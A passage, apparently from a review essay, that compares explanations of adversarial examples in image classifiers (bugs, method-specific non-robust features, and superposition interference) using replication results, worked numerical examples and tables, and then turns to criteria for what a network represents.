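where F is the averaged output, x the clean image and x′ the altered one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they separate. The divisor ρ(y, t) is the average distance between a clean image of the original class y and a clean image of the class t that the attack aimed for. A score of 1 therefore means that the other networks see as large a difference between x and x′ as between, say, an ordinary cat and an ordinary dog. A score near 0 means that they see almost no difference, and the perturbation has exploited something peculiar to the attacked network.

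To illustrate the scale, suppose the ensemble distinguishes cats from dogs and normally gives the correct class a 95 percent probability. If an attack lowers the ensemble's probability for a cat to 90 percent, the score is just under 0.10. If it lowers the probability to 50 percent, the score is about 0.54. Crawford and colleagues report the share of successful attacks below several cut-offs, the highest of which is 0.10.

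| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | The same share after sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

(The last column is from an experiment described below.) These are shares of successful attacks, and at 1/255 most attacks failed. As a share of all test images, bugs rise from roughly a fifth at 1/255 to more than a third at 3/255, then fall almost to zero.

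A network can still have bugs at 8/255, since Nakkiran's attack used that budget and found a non-transferring example for nearly every image. Bugs probably need only a small change, whereas the standard attack, when given a larger budget, seems to continue after the label flips and add whatever else raises the target class's score. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive features shape most of the loss surface during training, so the gradient tends to follow them where possible. The attack budget therefore affects what kind of direction the search finds.

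Adversarial training changes these percentages but does not eliminate bugs. Among successful attacks on an adversarially trained network, 36.6 percent scored below 0.10 at 8/255 and 3.5 percent at 32/255, though far fewer attacks succeeded than on standard networks. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, standard networks showed a pattern similar to the one on CIFAR-10 but spread over larger budgets, with 34.7 percent below 0.10 at 3/255 and 10.3 percent at 8/255.

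The score measures whether sibling networks respond to a perturbation, which is not quite the same as whether the data contain the pattern. If only one network in five learned a faint but genuine regularity, an attack that exploited it would look like a bug. Conversely, all five networks share a design and a training recipe, so a weakness caused by the design would look like a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues state their assumption that networks trained from different seeds should learn much the same features. They cite evidence for this in convolutional networks, which include ResNets, and warn that the assumption may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs.

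The 52.1 percent transfer rate in Nakkiran's experiment was between networks of identical design, and agreement looks weaker across designs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares where different classifiers are sensitive to attack. It finds near-zero similarity between pairs of standard models but consistently positive similarity between robust models, even when their architectures differ. Adversarial examples also transferred better among the robust models. These results fit the view that much of a standard model's sensitivity is specific to that model.

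### Bugs break easily

If an adversarial example uses a predictive pattern, it should survive the small distortions that the network learned to ignore during training. Crawford and colleagues tested this with the random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes they had used as training augmentation. They attacked test images at a perturbation size of 16/255, using both an ordinary attack and Nakkiran's two-part loss, which produces adversarial images that don't transfer to other networks. After distortion, 95.1 percent of the ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label, compared with only 3.9 percent of the non-transferring ones. Another 85.7 percent of the non-transferring images reverted to the original picture's label.

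The contrast is that large partly because the images were made with Nakkiran's loss, which preserves evidence for the original class that the network can fall back on. Still, the test takes little compute and needs no ensemble. Crawford and colleagues mention it as an alternative measure, but caution that it depends on the strength of the distortions and works only if the network saw those distortions in training.

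The fragility also shows in the shape of the loss surface. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss for the attacker's label around individual adversarial images, moving the pixels along two random directions. The surface curved about as gently around images that used data features as it does around natural photographs. Around bugs it formed a narrow pit, so a small random step was enough to leave it.

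This suggested trying sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change to them. Other researchers had noticed that it makes networks slightly more robust and had guessed that it teaches them more robust features. In the experiments of Crawford and colleagues, at an attack size of 1/255, it cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3 to 27.8 percent and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5 to 79.1 percent. But the average change needed to manipulate a data feature stayed at 0.013 of the pixel range, about three levels out of 255, compared with 0.051, or thirteen levels, for an adversarially trained network. Sharpness-aware training evidently removed bugs but left the non-robust features in place, which would be hard to explain if the two were the same weakness.

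### Directions along which the data hardly vary

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* offers a geometric explanation of why a trained network would respond to something its data do not contain. It pictures natural images as a thin sheet in a much larger space. Training constrains the decision boundary only on the sheet, so the network's output can vary freely in the remaining dimensions. According to the model, training first pulls the boundary close to the whole sheet, then presses shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image ends up on its correct side. Shallow dimples suffice if the network's output changes steeply in directions perpendicular to the sheet. These steep slopes also put an adversarial example a short distance from every image. A step perpendicular to the sheet need not resemble the target class, which would explain why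 most perturbations look like noise.

Some of this is testable. When a ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, roughly matching the two phases. The same work approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and split adversarial perturbations into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples shown, the perpendicular part was almost enough on its own to change the prediction. The part along the sheet hardly affected the output but made visual sense. For example, when a handwritten 8 was being changed into a 2, this part began to open the loops.

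Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a simple case. Their sheet is flat: all the data lie in a subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input dimensions unused. The network has one hidden layer of m units, each of which outputs its weighted sum of the inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. When training adjusts a unit's weights, the adjustment is always a combination of training images, so it lies in the subspace too. The part of each weight vector that points out of the subspace never changes from its random starting value. If k units are active for a given input, then with high probability the gradient perpendicular to the data has a length of at least

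√( kℓ / 2md ).

With half of the units active and nine tenths of the dimensions unused, the gradient along the unused dimensions has a length of about 0.47. An input made of 3,072 values of typical size 1 has a length of about 55. If the network's output for that input were 2 and the network stayed linear, a step of about 4 would bring the output to zero. A steep gradient alone doesn't guarantee a nearby adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues prove separately that one exists when the unused dimensions greatly outnumber the hidden units. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the network more robust along the unused dimensions.

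This direction is a clear artifact because it consists of leftover random numbers. Another seed would leave different ones, so there is no obvious reason for the attack to transfer. The dimpled manifold account, by contrast, has to explain why perturbations do transfer, which its proponents list as their main open problem.

Height above the sheet is also an extreme case of the gap that Ilyas and colleagues concede in their definitions. Adding a large multiple of this height to a robust feature changes nothing on natural images but lets an attacker reverse the sum. Nakkiran objects more generally that every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all the data, so the definition provides little information about the data unless one restricts which functions to consider. An auditor can address this by asking whether variation along the direction itself predicts the label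 in ordinary images, rather than whether some function that includes the direction does.

Real photographs lie mostly, but not entirely, in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 98 directions capture 90 percent of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 capture 95 percent. The other 2,856 share the last 5 percent. Training hardly touches these directions, so one would expect to find leftover random weights there. But they could also contain faint predictive patterns, like the second number in the two-number example, which has a tiny variance and a large weight. The fact that a direction lies off the main sheet therefore doesn't show whether it reflects leftover weights or a predictive pattern. Attacks also don't have to leave the sheet. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) finds that attacks confined to an approximation of it succeed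 more often than attacks that leave it.

### Shortcuts of one training method

The second argument grants that different networks share non-robust features. Li and colleagues object that Ilyas and colleagues measured the features' usefulness only with supervised classifiers, the same kind of network they had extracted the features from. They compare these features to backdoors, in which someone stamps a meaningless patch on training images of one class and the network learns to respond to the patch. Backdoors show that a pattern can help a classifier without meaning much. Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should help under several quite different training methods.

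They chose four. Supervised training uses labels. Contrastive training uses none, and teaches a network to give two distorted copies of one image similar activations and different images dissimilar ones. Masked-image training hides patches of an image and has the network fill them in. Diffusion training adds noise and has the network remove it. To compare these methods, Li and colleagues trained a network with each, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its activations. The accuracy of that classifier is the usefulness U. They did this with ordinary images and with robust and non-robust versions of the dataset, which they made by filtering images through supervised models. For a version g and a training method T, the relative usefulness is

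RU(g, T) = U(g, T) / U(ordinary images, T),

and the cross-method usefulness is the lowest RU over the four methods.

| Training images | Masked-image | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised | Reported worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.672 |
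| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.134 |

On CIFAR-10, non-robust images did slightly better than robust ones under supervised training but much worse under the other three methods. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the reported worst cases don't match the lowest entries in their rows, which are 0.691 and 0.074, but the gap is large either way.

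Adversarial examples showed the same divide, transferring well between three supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNets. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

Much of this can be explained by how the networks are trained. The non-robust images look like ordinary photographs whose visible content is unrelated to their labels, and the only clue to the label is a perturbation with a total length of at most 0.5. A supervised network is trained on the labels, so using that clue lowers its loss. The other methods train the network without labels. A network that fills in missing patches can lower its loss a great deal by learning about shapes and colours, but reproducing an almost invisible pattern hardly helps. If the network discards the pattern,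 no linear classifier can recover it afterwards. The low scores therefore show that these methods don't preserve such patterns, which may still predict the label.

Relative usefulness isn't corrected for guessing. If a method reached 80 percent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a classifier that only guessed would score 0.125. The non-robust CIFAR-10 scores of 0.307 to 0.512 are poor, but probably better than guessing.

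A later version of Li and colleagues' work instead extracted non-robust features from the methods that use no labels. Features from a contrastive network gave 60.0 percent accuracy when another contrastive network trained on them, 18.7 percent under supervised training, and close to chance under the other two methods. Features from a diffusion model gave 31.1 percent under diffusion training and 14 to 18 percent under the other methods. Each method apparently has its own non-robust features. This supports the claim that such features are specific to a method, but it also makes them harder to dismiss as a quirk of supervised learning.

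The divide is not absolute either, because some of the failure to transfer came from how the attack was set up. Li and colleagues attacked a classifier built on contrastive features by raising the contrastive training loss, and its accuracy fell only from 78.5 to 70.3 percent. Accuracy fell to 59.8 percent when the attack left out the distortions and extra layer used in contrastive training, and to 33.2 percent when it simply pushed the altered image's activations away from the original's. Attacking the classification loss directly reduced accuracy to 0.8 percent.

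Evidence from outside Li's four methods is mixed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to make adversarial CIFAR-10 images, then tested them on simple classifiers built on hand-designed features, which count the orientations of edges in each part of an image. The classifiers lost between 16.6 and 59.1 percent of their accuracy, which was low to begin with. The edge counts aren't learned, so at least some perturbations affect more than one method's learned shortcuts. But edge counts may be sensitive to any noise, and one result suggests that they are. The one-step attack always did more damage to these classifiers than the iterated one. Hsain and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks adapt too closely to the network they were made on. Another possibility is that the one-step attack adds more noise,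 because it changes every pixel by the full amount allowed.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions instead of a fixed list of class labels. Starting from random noise, they used gradient ascent to make many images that CLIP matched to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" far more strongly than it matches real photographs to a vague caption. These images varied along more than 135,000 effective dimensions out of 150,528, while natural images of one kind vary along about 20. A string of random letters gave the same result. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the number was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and across 18 networks, robustness rose as this number fell.

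Part of that number must come from the starting noise, which already varies in every direction. Even so, CLIP classifies a slightly altered version of almost any noise as a bedroom, so extreme sensitivity to invisible changes is not confined to supervised classifiers. The experiment doesn't show whether CLIP is sensitive to the same patterns as they are.

Even if Li and colleagues are right, and a supervised classifier relies on a pattern that no other training method would pick up, an auditor of that classifier should still report the pattern, because the classifier computes it and uses the result. But the auditor can't assume that a model trained differently has the same feature, or that the pattern reveals anything about the objects in the pictures beyond its correlation with the label. Auditors should treat a bug differently. It is also a fact about the model, and an important one for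 security because an attacker can exploit it, but it is a direction along which ordinary images hardly vary, so it does not explain the model's decisions on those images.

### The dispute over robust datasets

Li and colleagues also questioned the other half of the original evidence, the robust dataset. In that experiment, a network resisted some attacks without adversarial training because it was trained on images filtered through a robust model. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) first raised this doubt in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, where they trained several networks on a robust version of CIFAR-10. A small convolutional network kept 52.9 percent accuracy against projected gradient descent at 8/255, but 0.0 percent against AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which need no gradient. The other three networks kept less than half a percent against AutoAttack.

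Tsilivis and colleagues traced the difference to overconfidence. Their networks made nearly every prediction with almost total confidence, which left the gradient of the loss almost zero around correctly classified images. Projected gradient descent uses that gradient to search for adversarial examples, so it failed to find them even though they were close by.

Li and colleagues at first reported a similar collapse in accuracy, from 15.7 percent under projected gradient descent to 3.7 percent under AutoAttack, for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. They concluded that no evidence remained for extractable robust features in real data. Their later version raised the AutoAttack figure to 18.9 percent and limited the conclusion to features that work across training methods. It also showed how much the result depends on routine choices, since adding flips and crops during training raised accuracy under AutoAttack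 from 8.2 to 19.5 percent. Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without flips and crops. Ilyas and colleagues originally reported 21.9 percent at this radius, so their result largely holds for small ℓ2 attacks.

Results differ for larger attacks. At 8/255, the replication by Crawford and colleagues got 61.6 percent with adversarial training and 2.0 percent with the robust dataset. Li and colleagues had taken this kind of gap as a sign that models have a weakness beyond their features, and bugs would be an obvious candidate. Crawford and colleagues checked this with their ensemble score. Among successful attacks on the network trained on robust images, 40.3 percent scored below 0.10 at 3/255, but only 9.6 percent did at 8/255. The sibling networks therefore responded to more than nine in ten of the successful attacks at the larger budget, which points to non-robust features.

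They confirmed this by filtering the data a second time, using the network trained on the robust dataset. If that network used robust features, the new images should have resembled the pictures whose activations they were made to match. Instead, they still looked like the pictures they started from, as images in a non-robust dataset do, which indicated that the network had reverted to non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues argue that this is hard to prevent, because robust features can be made up of many useful non-robust ones, and a dataset doesn't determine which function a network will learn from it.

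None of this affects the fixed-label experiment, which relies on accuracy on unaltered images. It also doesn't show that real data lacks robust features, since the adversarially trained network must be using something that withstands attack on 61.6 percent of images. But the attempt to pass those features on through the images alone fails. An auditor who knows that a developer has cleaned the training data in this way still has to test the finished model.

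## The case that they are overlaps between real features

A direction can also be built from real features without being a feature itself. If the directions a network uses for different features overlap, an attack can nudge many features slightly so that their side effects add up to favor the wrong class. Researchers have looked for this overlap in both the pictures and the network's activations.

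### Small parts of meaningful patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, asked whether a non-robust feature responds to an artifact of the dataset, unrelated to the object in the picture, or to a small part of something meaningful. The texture of a dog's nose, for example, predicts "dog" well but looks like noise on its own. They call features of the second kind "entangled" with robust features.

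One test for entanglement used networks trained on adversarial images with random or fixed labels, so that they would rely on non-robust features. The networks were then tested on CIFAR-10 images filtered through a robust network, which should contain only robust features. If non-robust features were unrelated artifacts, the random-label network should score no better than guessing, and the fixed-label network should score worse because robust features would point it to the wrong classes. Both networks beat the 10 percent expected from guessing. The random-label network scored 21 to 23 percent and the fixed-label network 11 to 14 percent.

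The margin is small for the fixed-label network, the one that rules out leakage from robust features. The replication by Crawford and colleagues also showed that the filter leaves some non-robust features in the images. But a filter network trained against larger attacks should let fewer of them through, and neither score fell much as the attack radius used to train it rose from 1/16 to 1. This favours entanglement for at least some features.

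Springer and colleagues also found that a little adversarial training makes a network's features easier for other networks to use. A standard network correctly classified 58.3 percent of images filtered through another standard network, but 79.9 percent of images filtered through a network trained against attacks of radius 1/16. Targeted attacks made on a slightly robust network also succeeded on networks of other designs far more often than attacks made on a standard network, which mostly failed.

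An entangled feature is real evidence for the class, as a nose is evidence for a dog. Features inside a network can also affect each other when they share only the space that stores them.

### Superposition and interference

A layer with m activations has room for m directions at right angles to each other. If the network represents more features than that, some of the directions must overlap, which is what Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call superposition. Suppose feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, so that the activations are h = Σ a_i v_i. A later layer can read feature j by multiplying h by v_j, which gives

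v_j · h = a_j + Σ_(i≠j) a_i (v_j · v_i).

The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is interference, the false signal from every other feature whose direction overlaps with v_j.

Networks can tolerate interference when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. For example, a single number can store two features if one pushes it up and the other pushes it down, h = a₁ − a₂. A unit that outputs h when h is positive, and zero otherwise, reads a₁ correctly whenever the second feature is absent. A unit that does the same with −h reads a₂ correctly whenever the first is absent. Errors occur only when both features are present. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of variance this readout misses shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer, while a purely linear readout always misses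 at least half.

Superposition is useful in common models because they compute many outputs from fewer activations. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 activations. Llama 3 8B, a language model, scores more than 128,000 vocabulary entries from 4,096 activations. Sparsity keeps interference between features small on natural inputs, but an attacker can activate combinations of features that natural inputs never contain.

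### Four classes in two dimensions

Suppose the input lists the evidence for each of four classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network can store this list in only two dimensions, so it places the classes at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4.

With evidence (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0.2), the network stores the point (0.6 − 0, 0.3 − 0.2) = (0.6, 0.1). The readout is 0.6 for class 1 and 0.1 for class 2, so the network correctly chooses class 1.

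Stevinson and colleagues prove which small change of a given ℓ2 length best moves a linear network from a source class s to a target class t. When each class has the same direction for storing and reading, the evidence for class i should change in proportion to

v_i · (v_t − v_s).

For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the four products are −1, +1, +1 and −1. The attacker therefore changes the evidence by (−0.13, +0.13, +0.13, −0.13).

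| Class | Direction | Evidence before | Evidence after | Readout before | Readout after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 90° | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 180° | 0.00 | 0.13 | −0.60 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 270° | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.10 | −0.36 |

The network now predicts class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. The gap between the two readouts has changed by 0.52. Half of that comes from real changes in the evidence for classes 1 and 2, and the other half comes from interference from classes 3 and 4.

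A network with four dimensions could store the classes at right angles. Each readout would then equal the evidence, so the prediction would flip only when the correct answer did. The same change would leave class 1 ahead, 0.47 to 0.43. An attacker with the same ℓ2 budget could flip the prediction by changing only the first two entries, each by about 0.18, but class 2 would then really have more evidence, 0.48 to 0.42.

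The two-dimensional network can also fail without an attacker. It stores the evidence (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0) as (0.1, 0.3) and wrongly chooses class 2. It classifies well only if opposite classes rarely both have strong evidence.

### Vulnerability grows with crowding

Elhage and colleagues studied small networks that compress a list of features into a narrower hidden layer and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the first output is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), so an attacker can also change the first output through each input with a weight of ±ε.

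The effect can be large even when each overlap ε is small. If a network stores 100 features of equal length in 20 dimensions, the overlaps must have a typical size of at least 0.2. With 99 overlaps of exactly 0.2, the best ℓ2 attack moves an output √(1 + 99 × 0.04) ≈ 2.2 times as far as it could without superposition. Only a fifth of that movement comes from the feature the output is meant to represent. If the attack budget instead limits each input separately, as in an ℓ∞ attack, the output moves 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8 times as far.

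In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, because when features are sparse, superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks 80 percent as large as the input. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of this applies to real networks.

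Gorton and Lewis continued these experiments with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, from every input down to one input in ten. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs, which Gorton and Lewis don't explain. They then trained networks on the same kinds of data with adversarial examples mixed in. These robust networks stored fewer features per dimension than standard ones and had about half the average interference. They also withstood attacks better than their feature counts alone would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

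Elimadi proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. The abandoned features had more interference on average than the kept ones, which tended to form opposite pairs. If this is right, the fall in superposition is a by-product of dropping fragile features. That leaves open whether overlap made those features fragile.

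### Attacks that follow the arrangement

Stevinson and colleagues built a larger version of the four-class task, in which each class has one or more pieces of evidence and the correct label is the class with the largest total. Since they could recompute the correct label after any change, they counted an attack as successful only if the prediction changed and the correct label did not.

Projected gradient descent found perturbations close to the ones their formula predicts. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This close match is partly expected because the network is linear, so the gradient that the attack follows is almost the formula itself. An attack that uses no gradients is a more independent check, and its perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.55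 with the predicted ones in the 90-class network.

Removing the overlap is a stronger test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The number of classes can't explain the vulnerability of the narrower networks, because accuracy under attack was 11.1 percent with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2 percent with ten classes in five. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes left the evidence for that class unchanged.

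They also used the task to study transfer. Networks tend to arrange features so that those that often appear together interfere little, so correlations in the data limit the possible arrangements. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs that appeared together, 33 percent transferred. In a third dataset, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, and the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, so 98 percent of attacks transferred. The arrangements could still differ by a rotation, but rotating every direction together doesn't change the overlaps, so the best attack stays the same.

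This complicates the usual reading of transfer as a sign that a perturbation carries a predictive pattern of the data. In the ring experiment, independently trained networks assign an altered input to the same new class, although by construction it does not belong there. Crawford and colleagues' seed-ensemble score would probably count many such attacks as using data features, so a high score could come from shared overlaps as well as from evidence for the new class.

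### Overlap in image classifiers

The features of a real classifier are mostly unknown, so Stevinson and colleagues measured overlap between vectors they could observe directly, the weight vectors that compute the ten class logits. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, on CIFAR-10, with a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 numbers just before the logits. In one attack that changed the classification from truck to car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between those classes.

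For each attack, they compared the actual effect on the eight uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The last two columns of the table come from a related run and show accuracy on ordinary images and under an attack of 2/255.

| Bottleneck width | Correlation of attack with overlaps | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
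| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Some of the correlation at narrow widths follows from the design. When the bottleneck has only two numbers, the amounts by which an attack raises the "car" logit and lowers the "truck" logit almost entirely determine both numbers, and therefore the other eight logits. The correlation shows that attacks use the overlaps, but not that the networks would be safe without them.

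The accuracy figures suggest they would not be. Widening the bottleneck to ten removed most of the overlap between classes, yet accuracy under attack barely rose. Among the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from 20 to 15 percent. Overlap in earlier layers might keep the wide networks vulnerable, or there might be another cause.

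A network can also develop a bottleneck without anyone adding one. Training often penalises large weights, and a stronger penalty makes the activations vary along fewer dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty, the number of dimensions that held 95 percent of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Sparse autoencoders as a proxy

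To measure superposition throughout a real network, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A layer with more superposition should be harder to approximate, so they used the reconstruction error as a proxy. They compared ResNet-18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. For a given number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

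The autoencoder's error could also fall because adversarial training leaves fewer features active, although Gorton and Lewis write that they know of no change in a network other than reduced overlap that would lower it. Suppose a standard network activates ten features on a typical image, all at right angles, and the autoencoder can use only eight directions. It will miss two features. If adversarial training leaves six features active, the same autoencoder can capture them all, so the error falls even though neither network has any overlap. Shi and colleagues also warn that untested confounds limit what can be inferred from this proxy about feature counts and interference.

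The autoencoders gave a second, more direct sign of interference. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 directions on average, while images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351, about 2.8 times as many. In earlier stages the increase was at most about 40 percent. An attack that nudges many features at once should have this effect, but an autoencoder might also need extra directions to approximate any unusual activation.

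In a preliminary experiment on a CLIP model's image encoder, Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. Between 89 and 99 percent of the attacked images stayed misclassified, depending on the layer, so sums of learned directions can carry most of an attack's effect. But the autoencoder had 49,152 directions for a 768-dimensional space, and a set that large can approximate many vectors with no natural meaning.

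Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different result with another measure. They calculated each autoencoder direction's share p_i of the total activation and then an effective number of features,

F = exp( −Σ p_i ln p_i ).

Four equally active directions give F = 4. If one direction has 70 percent of the activation and three have 10 percent each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons to measure superposition.

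Adversarial training did not always lower the number of effective features, which suggests that robustness does not always require less superposition. Training cut the number by up to 60 percent on ten-class problems but raised it to as much as twice its original value on two-class problems. Wider networks were also more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many.

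These results contradict the simple prediction, but F is an imperfect measure of interference. It measures how activation is spread over the learned directions but not the angles between them, so a layer with spare dimensions could gain features without making them overlap. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks, because the absolute count depends on how the autoencoder was built.

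The controlled experiments establish that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. It isn't necessary, since the two-number classifier that Ilyas and colleagues analysed is easy to fool even though it doesn't pack features into too few dimensions. We don't yet know whether superposition is the main cause of vulnerability in large models. The test that Shi and colleagues identify as missing is to reduce overlap in a trained network, without changing its width or harming its accuracy, and see whether the network becomes more robust.

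### Why relabelled images can still teach

Networks trained on relabelled adversarial images can classify ordinary ones, and any account of adversarial examples has to explain why. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. The four-class example shows how this could work.

An attack towards class 2 changes the evidence with signs (−, +, +, −) if the input started as class 1, (+, +, −, −) if it started as class 3, and (0, +, 0, −) if it started as class 4. With random target labels, a second network is trained on many examples of each kind, all labelled 2. The evidence for class 2 rises in every example, while the evidence for classes 1 and 3 rises about as often as it falls. The network can therefore learn that the second entry indicates class 2, which is also true of ordinary inputs.

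Fixed labels prevent some of this cancellation. If class 1 always becomes class 2, class 2 always becomes class 3, and so on, the evidence for class 3 rises in attacks towards class 2 as well as class 3. A second network couldn't learn from the perturbations alone which of the two classes the third entry indicates. The opposite pairs make this case extreme. With overlaps of 0.2 or less, the evidence for the target class would always change at least twice as much as the evidence for any uninvolved class, so the second network could still learn the correct association. On this account, we would expect a positive but lower fixed-label score, as the original experiments found, though we can't predict its size from a four-class sketch.

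Under this explanation, as in Ilyas and colleagues' account, the perturbations contain real evidence for the new class, but the fragility comes from how the network stores features instead of how they vary in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the others and fragile in one that doesn't. In the example, the evidence for class 1 is perfectly robust, but the network computes that evidence minus the evidence for class 3. This resembles Goh's mixtures, except that the unwanted part is a useful feature of another class.

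### Reading a direction as one concept

In the two-dimensional network, the attack from class 1 to class 2 moves the activations along a direction of 135 degrees. This direction is halfway between those of classes 2 and 3, and no class has it as its own. An auditor who found it by following the gradient would see that it reliably turns class 1 into class 2, and might call it the "class 2" direction, a name that leaves out three of the four changes in the evidence.

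Even class 2's own direction is ambiguous. A shift in the 90-degree direction can mean more evidence for class 2 or less evidence for class 4, and later layers receive the same signal in both cases. The meaning of a direction also depends on what else the network stores nearby. Stevinson and colleagues compare two networks that each store three classes in a plane, with classes 1 and 2 at right angles. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3 if class 3 lies halfway between them, but the same attack changes it strongly if class 3 is turned 90 degrees from there.

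The inputs that activate a direction most strongly may not reveal that it is a mixture. Szegedy and colleagues' results with random directions already suggested this, and Shi and colleagues describe a similar result for BERT, a language model. People found common patterns in 80 percent of the sets of sentences that strongly activated single coordinates and 82 percent of the sets for random directions, compared with 14 percent of randomly chosen sets.

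The alternative is to break the direction down into its component features and test each one separately on ordinary inputs. Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for this, but they introduce their own errors. Shi and colleagues report that a larger autoencoder can split one feature into several, and that a direction for a general concept can fail to activate when one for a more specific concept is active. The list of components is therefore also an estimate, and an auditor who gets the same list from autoencoders of different sizes has more reason to trust it.

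## What counts as something the model represents

An auditor with a trustworthy list of component features still has to decide what it takes for a model to represent something. Philosophers of cognitive science have long argued about this for brains. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns conditions that many of them accept into tests for neural networks. Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a "representation", but Harding uses the word more strictly, for something that can explain behaviour because the model would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property.

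### Three criteria

On Harding's account, a set of activations represents a property Z of the inputs if the activations carry information about Z, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent Z.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts Z from the activations, and checks it on new inputs. The mutual information between Z and the activations h is

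I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows h. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h). If Z has two equally common values, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about Z.

Many things carry information about something else, as tree rings do about a tree's age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that a system can have high mutual information with something without representing it. To count as a representation, a state must also affect what the system does because of what the state is about.

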